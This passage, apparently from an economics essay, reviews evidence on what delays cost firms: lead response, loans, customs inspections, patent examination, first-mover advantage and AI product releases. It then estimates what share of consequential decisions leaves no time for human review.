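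One study covered 1.25 million enquiries to 42 companies. According to Fronetics' *50% of Sales Go to the Vendor That Responds First*, firms that tried to make contact within an hour were nearly seven times as likely to qualify the lead (establish that the enquirer was a serious prospect) as those that waited an hour longer.

If the delay caused the whole difference, a firm that waited an extra hour would lose about 85% of its serious prospects. The true effect is probably much smaller, because nobody assigned the delays at random. Firms that call back promptly may also have better salespeople or products, and staff within a firm may call the most promising enquirers first. Someone who writes at ten in the morning is probably more likely than someone who writes at midnight to get a quick call and be there to answer it. The 85% refers to qualified leads, not all of which become sales.

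Elkington also had a commercial interest. He was chief executive of InsideSales.com, a sales software company, when he and Oldroyd presented an earlier study of response times (Elkington and Oldroyd (2007), in *MIT Lead Response Management Study*).

Some effect is still likely, because people looking for a supplier often write to several, and the first to call may get the business. But judgement can have taken up hardly any of the 42 hours. An enquiry takes a minute or two to read and sits unread for the rest of the time. If software drafted a reply within seconds and an employee on duty spent ten minutes checking it, the firm would still be among the 37% that answer within the hour.

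### Faster loans and defaults

Between 2010 and 2016, American lenders that took the whole mortgage application online were about ten days, or 20%, faster than other lenders, and their share of the market rose from 2% to 8%. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) reports these figures, using data on nearly every American mortgage from those years. The speed comparison controls for differences between borrowers, loans and places.

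Speed seems to have contributed to the growth, but convenience and marketing may have too, and the study doesn't estimate how much came from speed. We therefore can't use it to tell whether a lender loses 1% of its margin per day, as in the earlier loan example, or much more or less.

The online lenders in the study collected bank statements and tax returns electronically, compared them automatically with employment and property records, and brought their staff together in central offices. So they saved the ten days mainly by spending less time gathering and handling documents. Fuster and colleagues note that human underwriters still had a role.

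The online lenders' faster decisions did not lead to more defaults. Among mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that mainly serves lower-income borrowers, their default rate was about 25% lower than other lenders'. This may be because automatic checks catch mistakes and fraud that a clerk would miss. Online borrowers may also be less likely to default for reasons the data don't record.

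Faster payouts did increase defaults at an online lender in Mexico that makes loans of about $75 to $150 for up to 30 days. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, examined 11,512 of its loans. The lender sent approved loans to its bank in batches, two to four times a day and at irregular times. Applicants who just missed a batch waited almost ten hours longer on average than those who just made it. Borrowers didn't know about the batches, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

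The extra wait reduced the default rate by 5.6 percentage points, or 21%. First-time borrowers received 1,785 pesos on average, so the wait saved the lender about 100 pesos per loan if defaulters repaid nothing. Profit per loan rose, and demand did not fall, at least in the short run. In the penalty formula, L(t) was negative because the lender gained by acting later.

The lender had already approved these loans, so the wait can't have improved its decisions. Burlando and colleagues think the wait changed how borrowers used the money. The effect came from married borrowers whose loans slipped to the next day, and who may have talked it over with their partners. Borrowers could hardly withdraw at this stage, so the study doesn't show how many would have gone to another lender if approval had taken ten hours longer.

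A simple comparison of fast and slow loans in the same data gives the opposite result, with slower loans defaulting more often. A likely reason is that applications with mistakes take longer to process and tend to come from riskier borrowers. An analyst who looked only at this correlation would have advised the lender to speed up. The comparison between American mortgage lenders has better controls but could still have this kind of error, which makes its 25% difference in defaults weaker evidence than the Mexican result.

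### A day at the border

International trade offers the closest thing to a market price for a day's delay. In *Time as a Trade Barrier*, Hummels and Schaur (2013) studied how exporters to the United States choose between air and sea. Air freight is more expensive but much faster, so the premium firms pay for it shows how much their customers value the time. They estimate that each day in transit is equivalent to a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1% of the goods' value. Trade in parts and components is the most sensitive to delay, perhaps because a missing part can stop a factory.

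These are percentages of the goods' value, and the loss can be a much larger percentage of profit. If an exporter makes a profit of 10% of a shipment's value and absorbs a cost of 1% of that value, it loses a tenth of its profit.

*Customs* (Volpe Martincus, Carballo and Graziano, 2015) comes closest to measuring how much firms lose by waiting for a human check. Uruguay's customs computer sends each export shipment either straight through or to officials who examine the documents and the goods. The choice depends on the firm, the product and the destination, but is otherwise random. This let the researchers compare exports that happened to be inspected with similar ones that weren't, using data on every Uruguayan export from 2002 to 2011.

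A 10% longer customs delay reduced exports by 3.8%. The loss built up over a year, as some buyers ordered less and others stopped buying from the exporter. The effect was stronger among newer buyers, who couldn't easily tell a random inspection from an unreliable supplier, so some of the damage seems to come from delays being unexpected. A firm that always takes three days may lose fewer customers than one that usually takes one day and occasionally takes five.

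The measured delay includes waiting for an inspector, moving the goods and inspecting them. The study also doesn't subtract the benefits of stopping tax fraud and illegal trade. Those benefits go mainly to the state and the public, while the exporter bears the delay. Exporters might therefore gain from abolishing inspections even if the country as a whole lost.

Review may cause only a small part of a delay, as data from Peru show. *Border Processing, Trade Costs and New Trade Policy* (Carballo, Graziano and colleagues, 2017) tracks imports through the port of Callao. Half the shipments took 12 days or less, and the slowest took more than 40. Storage made up about two-thirds of the total time on average, and customs took less than a fifth of the time for the median shipment. When processing took longer, firms left their goods in storage for less time, so part of the delay fell on days when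 the goods would have sat idle anyway.

The rest of the delay was still expensive. They estimate that ending physical inspections would save three days at the median and reduce trade costs by about 7%, or 2.3% for each day saved. Missed delivery dates account for about a quarter of the cost of border processing, and the rest comes from the spare time firms build into their schedules to avoid missing them. In a later version, *Import Processing and Trade Costs*, Carballo, Graziano and colleagues (2025) estimate that the total cost of import processing is equivalent to a tariff of up to 18%, or 13% if processing took a day and a half less.

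Other estimates are mostly lower. *The Heterogeneous Cost of Port-of-Entry Delays* (2014), also on Peru, puts an extra day at 1.6% of costs at the airport and 0.7% to 0.9% at the seaport. This difference is what one would expect if firms send their most urgent goods by air. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2019), which compares countries, finds that a day of border procedures is equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points, and that the effect comes from the time taken to prepare documents.

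Albania's results are harder to attribute to time alone. Its customs service sharply reduced physical inspections. According to *Trade Effects of Customs Reform*, when a shipment's chance of inspection fell below 50%, the expected time in customs fell by 7% and the value of imports rose by 7%. Relative to the change in time, that increase is about 2.6 times the response to delay in Uruguay. Fewer inspections may also have saved importers handling costs and trouble, which would have encouraged trade even if the goods had arrived no sooner.

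### Years at the patent office

Patent examination is one of the slowest reviews a firm can face. Hegde, Ljungqvist and Raj (2021) found in *Quick or Broad Patents?* that American startups that were eventually granted a patent waited an average of 0.7 years for an examiner, another 1.1 years for the examiner's first opinion, and 1.4 years more for final approval. Examiners handle many applications at once, so they probably spend only a small part of those 3.2 years on any one.

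Some patent examiners are habitually slower than others, and the patent office assigns applications to them more or less at random within each technical field. Hegde and colleagues used this variation to measure the effect of delay on 22,001 startups that had obtained their first patent. An extra year of examination reduced a startup's sales growth over the next five years by 20.4 percentage points and its employment growth by 12.8 points. It also reduced the startup's sales over those five years by $2.6 million and halved its chance of going public.

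Slow patent examination also hurt the startup's rivals. When one startup's examination was a year shorter, the sales of others in the same narrow field grew by an extra 5.7 percentage points over five years. Hegde and colleagues suggest that a quick decision lets rivals know sooner what the patent covers, so they can invest more confidently. Slow examination therefore hurts the startup without shifting its lost business to close competitors, whereas a slow reply to a customer might do both.

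### What a review of a given length would cost

The table brings the main results together. "Close to random" means that an accident of timing or assignment decided which cases faced the delay.

| Setting | Effect of delay | What took the time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing search | Loses 0.6% of revenue per 0.1 seconds | Machines | Randomised experiment |
| Google search | Loses 0.2% of searches at 0.1 seconds and 0.6% at 0.4 seconds | Machines | Randomised experiment |
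| Sales enquiries | About 85% fewer qualified leads after an extra hour | Mostly waiting | Correlation |
| Small loans in Mexico | 21% fewer defaults after an extra ten hours | Waiting | Close to random |
| American mortgages | Effect on revenue unknown; lenders that were ten days faster had no more defaults | Paperwork and waiting | Correlation with controls |
| Goods in transit | Loses 0.6% to 2.1% of value per day | Transport | Inferred from firms' choices |
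| Imports through Callao | Adds about 2.3% to trade costs per day | Inspection, handling and waiting | Partly random |
| Exports from Uruguay | Loses 3.8% of exports when the delay is 10% longer | Inspection and waiting for it | Close to random |
| Startups' first patents | Loses 20.4 points of five-year sales growth per year | Examination and waiting | Close to random |

The figures for goods in transit are the easiest to apply to a review. Suppose a $10,000 shipment waits while an employee checks its papers. At the rates Hummels and Schaur estimate, and assuming the loss grows evenly, a ten-minute delay would cost between 40 cents and $1.50, a day $60 to $210, and a week $420 to $1,470. The employee's wages for a ten-minute check would almost certainly cost more than the delay. If the same check takes a day because the papers sit in a tray, nearly all of the $60 to $210 comes from the time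 in the tray, and the firm can avoid that cost by starting sooner.

A one-day review would make up for its delay if it saved 0.6% to 2.1% of the value shipped, for example by preventing the complete loss of one or two shipments in a hundred. A one-week review would have to save 4% to 15%, and few checks of routine shipments are likely to save that much.

The Uruguayan results imply a larger loss of sales. If an exporter's goods normally clear in two days, a third day on every shipment makes the delay 50% longer. Exports would then fall by about 14%, if the relationship holds for a change that large. A ten-minute check would reduce them by only about 0.1%. But a firm that sells less also spends less on production. At a profit margin of 10%, losing 14% of exports costs the firm 1.4% of its former revenue, which is within the range for a day in transit. A week's review would more than quadruple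 the delay, and the effect of so large a change can't be estimated with any confidence.

For a startup, $2.6 million in lost sales per year of delay comes to about $50,000 per week, $7,000 per day and $50 for ten minutes. If an examiner needed another ten minutes to spot a claim that shouldn't be in the patent, the startup would hardly notice the delay, but the examiner's other applications would wait ten minutes as well.

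The mortgage data support only a comparison of times. The average application took about 50 days, so a one-day review would lengthen it by 2%. A one-week review would use up most of the ten days that online lenders saved.

The cost of a day's delay can differ greatly from averages like these, depending on when it happens. Volpe Martincus and colleagues give the example of bicycles bound for the United States. If the bicycles reach the importer's warehouse in May instead of April, they miss the peak of the season, and the importer has to store them or sell them at a lower price. A review that makes the shipment miss April could cost far more than 2% of its value per day, while the same review in February would cost almost nothing, because the bicycles would otherwise sit in a warehouse until spring.

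## Whether moving first or deciding fast pays

A firm that keeps no customer waiting can still fall behind a rival that enters a new market first or whose executives settle on a strategy sooner. Entering first and deciding quickly need not go together. A firm may deliberate for years and still be first into a market, and executives who decide within a week may choose to let another firm enter first.

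### What the first firm gains and what followers gain

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three ways the first firm in a market can benefit. First, it can lower its costs by learning from experience, and it may win the race for a patent. Second, it can take scarce assets, such as the best sites or suppliers, before anyone else wants them. Third, it can sign up customers who would later find it expensive to switch, perhaps because they have trained their staff to use its product.

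Followers have advantages too. They can benefit from the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait to see which technology works and what people will buy. A new technology may also let them enter the market while the pioneer's money and habits are still tied to the old one.

Copying an innovation often costs less than developing it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites research by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that they had copied 60% of the innovations within four years.

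### How often pioneers stay ahead

Early studies made pioneering look very profitable. In a widely used database of established businesses, pioneers of consumer goods had an average market share of 29%, compared with 12% for late entrants. But managers had classified their own businesses, and 52% of them chose "pioneer". The database also left out firms that had failed.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) tried to avoid both problems by reading books and magazines written when each market was new. In the 36 product categories where they could identify the first firm to sell, 47% of the pioneers had failed and only 11% still led their market. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting failures as zero. The survivors alone averaged 19%, so leaving out the failures would have nearly doubled the figure.

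Golder and Tellis also looked at the firms that led each market when it began to grow. These early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. Only 8% had failed, and more than half still led. The comparison with pioneers is biased in their favor, though, because Golder and Tellis picked them for already having done well, whereas a firm counted as a pioneer even if hardly anyone bought its product.

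Whether a firm counts as a pioneer also depends on how its market is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copying machines, nine years behind 3M. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier. If markets are defined narrowly enough, nearly every successful firm is the pioneer of something, and the claim that pioneers win cannot be disproved.

The choice of method may explain most of the apparent advantage of moving first. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, compared 66 earlier statistical tests, 54 of which had found an advantage. Tests were much more likely to find one if they measured market share rather than profit or survival. They were also more likely to find one if they studied individually selected industries or ignored how strong the competing firms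 were. The data suggest that tests with none of these questionable practices would find an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that leaving out failed firms affected the results. This seems to contradict Golder and Tellis, but both findings could be right. Leaving out failed firms can double pioneers' average market share without changing whether they do better than followers, since followers fail too.

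The best evidence for moving first concerns profit. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, Boulding and Christen (2003) allowed for stronger firms choosing to enter first. They found that pioneers earned more than followers for about 12 to 14 years and less after that, because their costs were higher. Pioneers earned less on average over the long run, but a firm that values early profits more than distant ones might still prefer to go first. They used the same database in which half the businesses called themselves pioneers, so their result probably describes early entrants that survived.

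Pioneers can keep a larger market share even when rivals can easily copy them. Lieberman and Montgomery report that in money market funds, the first firm to offer a type of fund had an average share of 29.2%, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third.

In 2026, Lieberman believed that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. He thinks large companies should usually follow quickly, while a small startup has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche within one. If he is right, large companies, which can best afford reviewers, also have the least to lose by entering a market second.

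Managers may still drop a review because they believe being first pays. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) describes experiments on where this belief comes from and how well it persists after attempts to correct it. A firm that overestimates the reward for being first will also overestimate what a review costs.

### Fast markets make a lead less durable

Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argue in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* that the pace of market and technological change can protect a pioneer's advantage or destroy it. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) makes a similar argument with examples. Hoover began selling upright vacuum cleaners in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. The technology changed just as slowly, so Hoover had decades to build its position. When both the market and the technology move quickly,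 followers can bring better products to customers the pioneer hasn't yet reached.

Some of Zawya's other examples show how easily people misremember a successful follower as the pioneer. The article calls Sony the first mover in personal stereos and Gillette the first in safety razors. Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic sold a personal stereo nine years before Sony, and that a razor called Star was on sale 27 years before Gillette's.

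Data on mobile phone companies support the theory better. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) followed 65 companies in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, when the industry moved from second- to third-generation networks. The new technology eroded first movers' advantage in both market share and profit, and fast market growth also eroded their advantage in market share. A company that rushed to be first with the old technology would therefore have kept less of its advantage once the new one arrived.

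### Executives who decide quickly

The best-known study of how executives make fast decisions, Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), covered only eight microcomputer firms. In 1984 and 1985, Eisenhardt interviewed every member of their top management. She timed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance, from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. Four firms took six weeks to four months, while the other four took six to 18 months and performed worse.

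The fast firms used more information than the slow ones, especially current figures on their operations and competitors, and compared more alternatives. Their chief executives took advice from experienced colleagues as part of deciding quickly, and the firms had ways of settling disagreements. At one of the slow firms, an executive complained of "a frustrating amount of decorum" and a need for consensus.

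An explanation drawn from eight firms in one turbulent industry may not hold elsewhere. Judge and Miller (1991) also found a link between decision speed and performance in fast-changing industries. In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that firms that decided faster had higher growth and profit afterwards.

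*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) combined 127 studies containing 239 effect sizes. The average effect on performance was 0.21 for decision speed, 0.22 for the speed of carrying decisions out, and 0.10 for the speed of responding to competitors. The effects varied with the setting and the research method.

If these figures are correlations, as is usual in such studies, decision speed accounts for only about 4% of the variation in firms' performance (0.21 squared). Assuming that speed and performance both follow a bell curve, about 57% of faster-than-average firms would perform better than average, compared with 43% of slower ones. For response speed, the split is 53% to 47%. If firms lost mainly by reacting too slowly to rivals, response speed should have the strongest effect, but its measured effect is the weakest. Response speed may be harder to measure, though, which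 would make its effect look smaller than it is.

Even the modest link between decision speed and performance may not mean that deciding faster helps, because success may itself speed up decisions. A profitable firm can afford good data and experienced advisers, and its executives have fewer painful choices to argue over. A failing firm may have to decide which factory to close, which is likely to take longer. Chief executives of successful firms may also remember their decisions as quicker than they were. Baum and Wally found that speed came before growth and profit, which makes it less likely that success caused the speed, but good management could have caused both.

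The time separating fast and slow firms' decisions is also much longer than most reviews take. In Eisenhardt's study, fast firms took about ten weeks on average to make a decision, and slow firms took a year. The slowest decision at a fast firm took four months. With another week for an outside check, it would still have taken over a month and a half less than the quickest decision at a slow firm. The study can't show whether a firm gains by deciding in a minute instead of an hour.

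### What a review takes out of a lead

Learning, good sites and loyal customers mostly take months or years to acquire, so a short review uses little of the time available, but that time has shrunk. Poletti, Engelland and Ling's *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times* cites a study of 46 innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in the early 1980s. Their own data show that this time continued to fall until 2004.

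Individual leads can be much shorter than the average. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, went on sale in May 1979, nine months before its first competitor, SuperCalc. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 16 weeks before Google opened its rival, Bard, to the public. The table shows how much of each lead a review would have used up if it had delayed the launch and the competitor had still launched when it did.

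| Lead over the first competitor | One-day review | One-week review | Twenty one-week reviews in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 years (average in the early 1980s) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 11% |
| Nine months (VisiCalc) | 0.4% | 3% | 51% |
| 16 weeks (ChatGPT over Bard) | 0.9% | 6% | All of it |

A single review hardly matters in any of these cases, but a long chain of approvals can use up a short lead. The firm could avoid most of this delay by having reviewers work at the same time or start before the product is finished.

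The table overstates the loss when competitors are imitators who start work only after seeing the product. A week's delay to the launch then delays them by a week too, so the pioneer receives its profits a week later but keeps its whole lead.

The loss is largest when a competitor has been developing the same thing independently and launches during the review. Suppose a rival is equally likely to launch on any day of the coming year, and being first is worth 10 million pounds more than being second. A one-week review has about a 2% chance of losing first place, which costs 190,000 pounds on average. A one-hour review costs about 1,100 pounds. Before a major launch, even a week's review may well be worthwhile, since a serious fault could easily cost more. Spending an hour reviewing each of a thousand small changes is harder to justify if every review delays the launch.

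VisiCalc's history also suggests that the order of entry may have little effect on which product wins. VisiCalc held off SuperCalc and then Microsoft's Multiplan, which arrived 30 months after VisiCalc. Lotus 1-2-3 entered 44 months after VisiCalc and overtook it, and Microsoft's Excel, which came out for Windows in October 1987, later overtook Lotus. An extra week of checking before any of these launches probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

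### Networks, patents and auctions

A messaging service becomes more useful as more people join it, so a small early lead can grow by itself. UCLA Anderson Review reports that such network effects seem to make digital platforms hard to dislodge, even for fast followers. They also make going first riskier, because it is hard to predict what people will want from a new kind of platform and hard to change the platform later. Both a delay and a mistake at launch can therefore do more harm in a network market than elsewhere.

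Network effects don't reliably protect the first firm, either. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which pioneers survived for less time, on average, where network effects were stronger. But network effects did help larger pioneers and those with more radical products. Facebook, which benefited greatly from network effects, entered the market after other social networks.

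Patents are closer to a race, because in most countries the first to file gets the patent. An inventor who files a day after a rival can lose it. But a lawyer's two-hour check of an application matters only if a rival files within those two hours. In the United States, an inventor can file a provisional application first and take up to a year to prepare the full one. A patent may stay valuable for a long time, since Boulding and Christen found that patent protection helped pioneers keep their profit advantage.

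Auctions differ in how much they reward speed. In a sealed-bid auction, bidding early gives no advantage, and bidders can deliberate until the deadline. In a Dutch flower auction, the price falls on a clock and the first buyer to stop it gets the flowers. Buyers have only seconds to act, but they can inspect the flowers and decide what to pay before the clock starts. Automated auctions for online advertising leave about a tenth of a second for each bid, so people can't review the bids one by one.

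### Releases by AI companies

ChatGPT succeeded without being the first of its kind. Two weeks before its release, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Meta withdrew the public demo within three days, after users showed that it produced convincing nonsense.

ChatGPT's 16-week lead over Bard gave OpenAI time to make its product the one people had heard of. It is harder to tell how much the lead contributed to ChatGPT's later growth, because OpenAI also kept improving the product. Most people can try another chatbot in a minute, so a company that relied only on its early start would probably lose them. Switching gets harder once a chatbot has stored a user's history and connected to their other accounts.

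The Chinese company DeepSeek challenged OpenAI's early lead in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI had released a similar model, o1-preview, a little over four months earlier. Within a week, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's American app store, so a follower could attract a mass audience quickly. But ChatGPT's users did not leave in large numbers. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025, up from 300 million in December. These totals don't show how many people used both products, or whether they stayed with ChatGPT because it came first or because they liked it better.

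OpenAI has also shown that a company can keep a lead through a long review. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of testing and safety work. No competitor released a better model in the meantime. OpenAI was probably far enough ahead to keep its lead while it waited, but a company with a rival a few weeks behind might have lost first place.

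Google, trying to catch up, made a mistake that a minute's review by an astronomer could have prevented. In a February 2023 advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, though investors may have been reacting to more than the wrong answer. Checking the advertisement need not have delayed Bard's release, since Google did not open it to the public for another six weeks.

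## What share of consequential decisions leaves no time for review

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, while a firm that spots a stale share price has a few millionths of a second to trade on it. How much the speed argument matters depends largely on how many decisions leave as little time as that trade.

Published estimates of this share are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that few tasks require superhuman speed, but they offer no count to support this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, lists decisions that can't wait for a person, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data, but doesn't estimate how common they are. Job surveys and data on AI agents provide some of what a rough estimate needs, and the rest has to be guessed.

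Here, a decision is consequential if getting it wrong costs somebody money, denies them something they are entitled to or puts them in danger. Both people and machines can make such decisions under latency-bound conditions. A driver who brakes for a child does so, because nobody else could check the decision in time.

### What job surveys measure

Workers surveyed for O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, rate how often their job requires them to meet strict deadlines. On the scale O*NET uses for frequency questions, 4 means at least once a week and 5 means every day. Singulariki's *Time Pressure*, which compiles the ratings, reports an average of 3.84 out of 5 across 894 occupations, so strict deadlines are common.

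The deadline rating is almost useless for finding decisions that must be made quickly, because a strict deadline can be days away. Judges score 4.73 and embalmers 4.74, while crossing guards, who may have seconds to stop a car, score 2.21.

O*NET also asks how serious the result would be if a worker made a mistake that was hard to correct. The average is 3.03, according to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*. Another question, which Virginia Career VIEW reproduces, concerns how workers' decisions affect other people and the employer's reputation and finances. Combining the three ratings would not identify hurried, important decisions, because a judge with a week to write a ruling would probably score near the top.

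The averages also give every occupation the same weight. Medical dosimetrists, who plan radiation treatment, have the highest score for time pressure. They count for as much as fast food and counter workers, a far larger group that scores 2.40.

In 2025, 18.5% of workers could largely set their own pace, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 percent of workers had a self-paced workload in 2025* (2026), whose figures reflect how many people hold each job. The share was 88.5% for managers but only 3.5% for healthcare practitioners and 3.4% for protective service workers, such as police officers and firefighters. People who make large financial decisions therefore seem to have much more control over their time than people who deal with immediate danger.

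But workers who can't set their own pace don't necessarily make split-second decisions. Building cleaners are as likely as protective service workers to lack that control. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers*, other people controlled the pace of work for 76.0% of workers in 2024, and those people may not need the work done quickly.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that 53.5% of workers could pause their work in 2025, meaning they could choose when to take short, unscheduled breaks. This doesn't measure how much time they have for decisions, since a receptionist who can't leave the desk may still have all day to make one.

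Job surveys also miss decisions that people no longer make. A bank's computer accepts or declines a card payment while the customer waits at the till. Nobody has the job of approving such payments one by one, so no occupational rating includes them.

### How fast companies need AI agents to be

Companies' use of AI agents gives a better idea of how urgent newly automated work is. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers of 86 agent systems that were in use or on trial and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 53 developers who reported how long their system could take to respond, 66% allowed minutes or longer and 17% had set no limit. It isn't clear whether the 66% includes the 17%, so between 17% and 34% of these systems needed to respond within seconds.

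Many of the agents do work that used to take people much longer, such as preparing requests for insurers to approve a treatment. Developers told Pan and colleagues that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. Only five of the 20 teams needed real-time responses, and two of those were building voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation.

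Of 60 agent systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Developers kept the number of steps low mainly to make the agents reliable. Experimental systems ran for longer.

The sample probably overstates how patient users are. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from events for agent developers. More importantly, the agents of 2025 often took seconds or minutes to respond, so companies could hardly use them for immediate decisions.

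General-purpose AI is still poor at urgent work. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested robot control on tasks with a time limit. Human operators scored 85.4%, while an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.0%. The agent reached 46.1% when the test counted only a hundredth of its computing time, so slowness caused much of the failure.

In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), the best model passed only 36% of tasks consistently. On web tasks it scored 52.2% and people scored 7.3%, perhaps because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. A person may therefore have time to press a button but not to work out whether they should.

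Few actions by AI agents seem irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by the company's customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An email can usually be delayed ten minutes for review, so the share of actions that were both irreversible and too urgent to review was probably well below 0.8%.

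That figure has its own weaknesses. Anthropic's model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were software engineering. A coding job with hundreds of small edits also counts far more toward the figure than a single large payment.

Human involvement has probably fallen since then. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend Claude Code's automatic check to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had explained in March that the check was meant to let users start a large task and walk away, which frequent requests for approval had prevented. Those requests were inconvenient, but most of the decisions could have waited for review.

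### Counting decisions

The estimates below are for Britain, because the London trading data are unusually detailed. These estimates combine round figures with guesses, and they depend more on the guesses than on the precision of the data.

Transport, healthcare and protective services employ about one American worker in six, and Britain is probably similar. Some consequential decisions in these jobs, such as braking or treating a patient who has stopped breathing, leave no time for review. If 20% of the consequential decisions in these jobs are of this kind, and 1% of those in other jobs, the overall share is 17% × 20% + 83% × 1%, or about 4%. If the shares are 5% and zero, the total is just under 1%.

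This 1% is the low estimate, and it leaves out decisions that machines already make. That is reasonable if a decision counts as consequential only when a mistake could cost at least 1,000 pounds or injure someone, since few card payments or share orders would qualify.

The central estimate includes card payments. If Britain's 34 million workers each make ten consequential decisions a day, they make 340 million in total, of which about 14 million, or 4%, are latency-bound. People in Britain also make roughly 80 million card payments a day, all counted as latency-bound, which brings the latency-bound total to 94 million out of 420 million decisions, or 22%.

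Including smaller automated decisions raises the latency-bound share further. The London Stock Exchange's 2.2 billion messages over nine weeks in 2015 come to about 50 million per trading day, which would raise the share to 31%. If 70 million people each see 100 online advertisements a day and ten companies bid to show each one, computers make 70 billion bids a day. Including those bids would raise the share above 99%, although a mistaken bid may lose only a fraction of a penny.

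The central estimate also depends on how finely one divides people's work into decisions. The share falls from 22% to about 6% if each worker makes 100 consequential decisions a day instead of ten, and rises to about 71% if each makes only one.

### Counting money

Britain's national income is about 3 trillion pounds a year. Aquilina and colleagues' estimates of race profits imply that traders exchange about 1.2 trillion pounds' worth of shares. If 22% of that trading takes place in races, as it did for the largest companies, about 0.26 trillion pounds depends on decisions that no person could review. Card payments add roughly 1 trillion. The total would then be 1.26 trillion pounds, or 30% of the 4.2 trillion in national income and share trading combined.

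Most of that 30% comes from card payments, where the customer has already decided what to buy and the bank's computer decides only whether to approve the payment. Without card payments, the share of decisions that leaves no time for review would be about 6%.

Counting currency trading would raise the share. Traders in London exchange more than 3 trillion pounds' worth of currency a day, about as much as the country earns in a year. If half of that trading is too fast to review, the overall share is about 50%, and the rest of the economy hardly affects the result.

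These figures exaggerate what is at stake, because someone who exchanges currency at the market price risks only a small part of the sum. A better measure is how much a decision can gain or lose. Trading races on the London market are worth about 60 million pounds a year. Suppose automatic card checks prevent losses of 1 billion pounds, or 0.1% of card spending, and good decisions elsewhere are worth 30 billion pounds, or 1% of national income. Decisions that leave no time for review then account for 1.06 billion of about 31 billion pounds, or about 3%.

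### Counting possible harm

Suppose that 10,000 deaths a year in Britain depend on decisions by doctors, drivers and others, and that 2,000 of these deaths depend on decisions made within seconds, mostly on the roads. Decisions that leave no time for review then account for 20% of the deaths. This figure may be too high, because some fatal road crashes follow from slower decisions, such as driving after drinking.

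The risk of nuclear war could outweigh all these deaths. If the chance of a war is one in a thousand each year, and it would kill 30 million people in Britain, the average is 30,000 deaths a year. A leader in Washington or Moscow who learns of an apparent missile attack may have ten minutes or less to respond, which is enough time to ask a few questions but not to investigate thoroughly. A war could also grow out of a crisis in which leaders have days to think.

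If a tenth of the nuclear risk comes from decisions with no time for review, such decisions account for 5,000 of the 40,000 expected deaths (3,000 nuclear and 2,000 other), or about 13%. The share is 5% if none of the nuclear risk comes from such decisions and 80% if all of it does.

Power grids affect the total much less. A 1% chance each year of a blackout that killed 10,000 people would add only 100 expected deaths a year. But some grid decisions are too fast for people to review. After a lightning strike on 9 August 2019, Britain lost several sources of generation almost at once. Automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to protect the rest of the network, and supplies were back within an hour. Engineers had decided long before what the equipment should disconnect.

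| Way of counting | Low | Central | High | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1% | 22% | Over 99% | Whether small automated decisions count |
| Money | 3% | 30% | 50% | Whether to count money exchanged or possible gains and losses |
| Expected deaths | 5% | 13% | 80% | How much of the nuclear risk comes from decisions made within minutes |

The results depend most on which small decisions are included. The low estimate for money is probably more useful than the central one for judging how much control people could lose, because it reflects what a decision can change. The count of decisions is the least useful, since it gives a bid for advertising space the same weight as a surgeon's decision to operate.

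### Few tasks need superhuman speed

On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that few kinds of task require superhuman speed. Trading, card checks, grid protection and close-in missile defence do, and some of these involve enormous numbers of decisions. Narrow automatic tools already handle these tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

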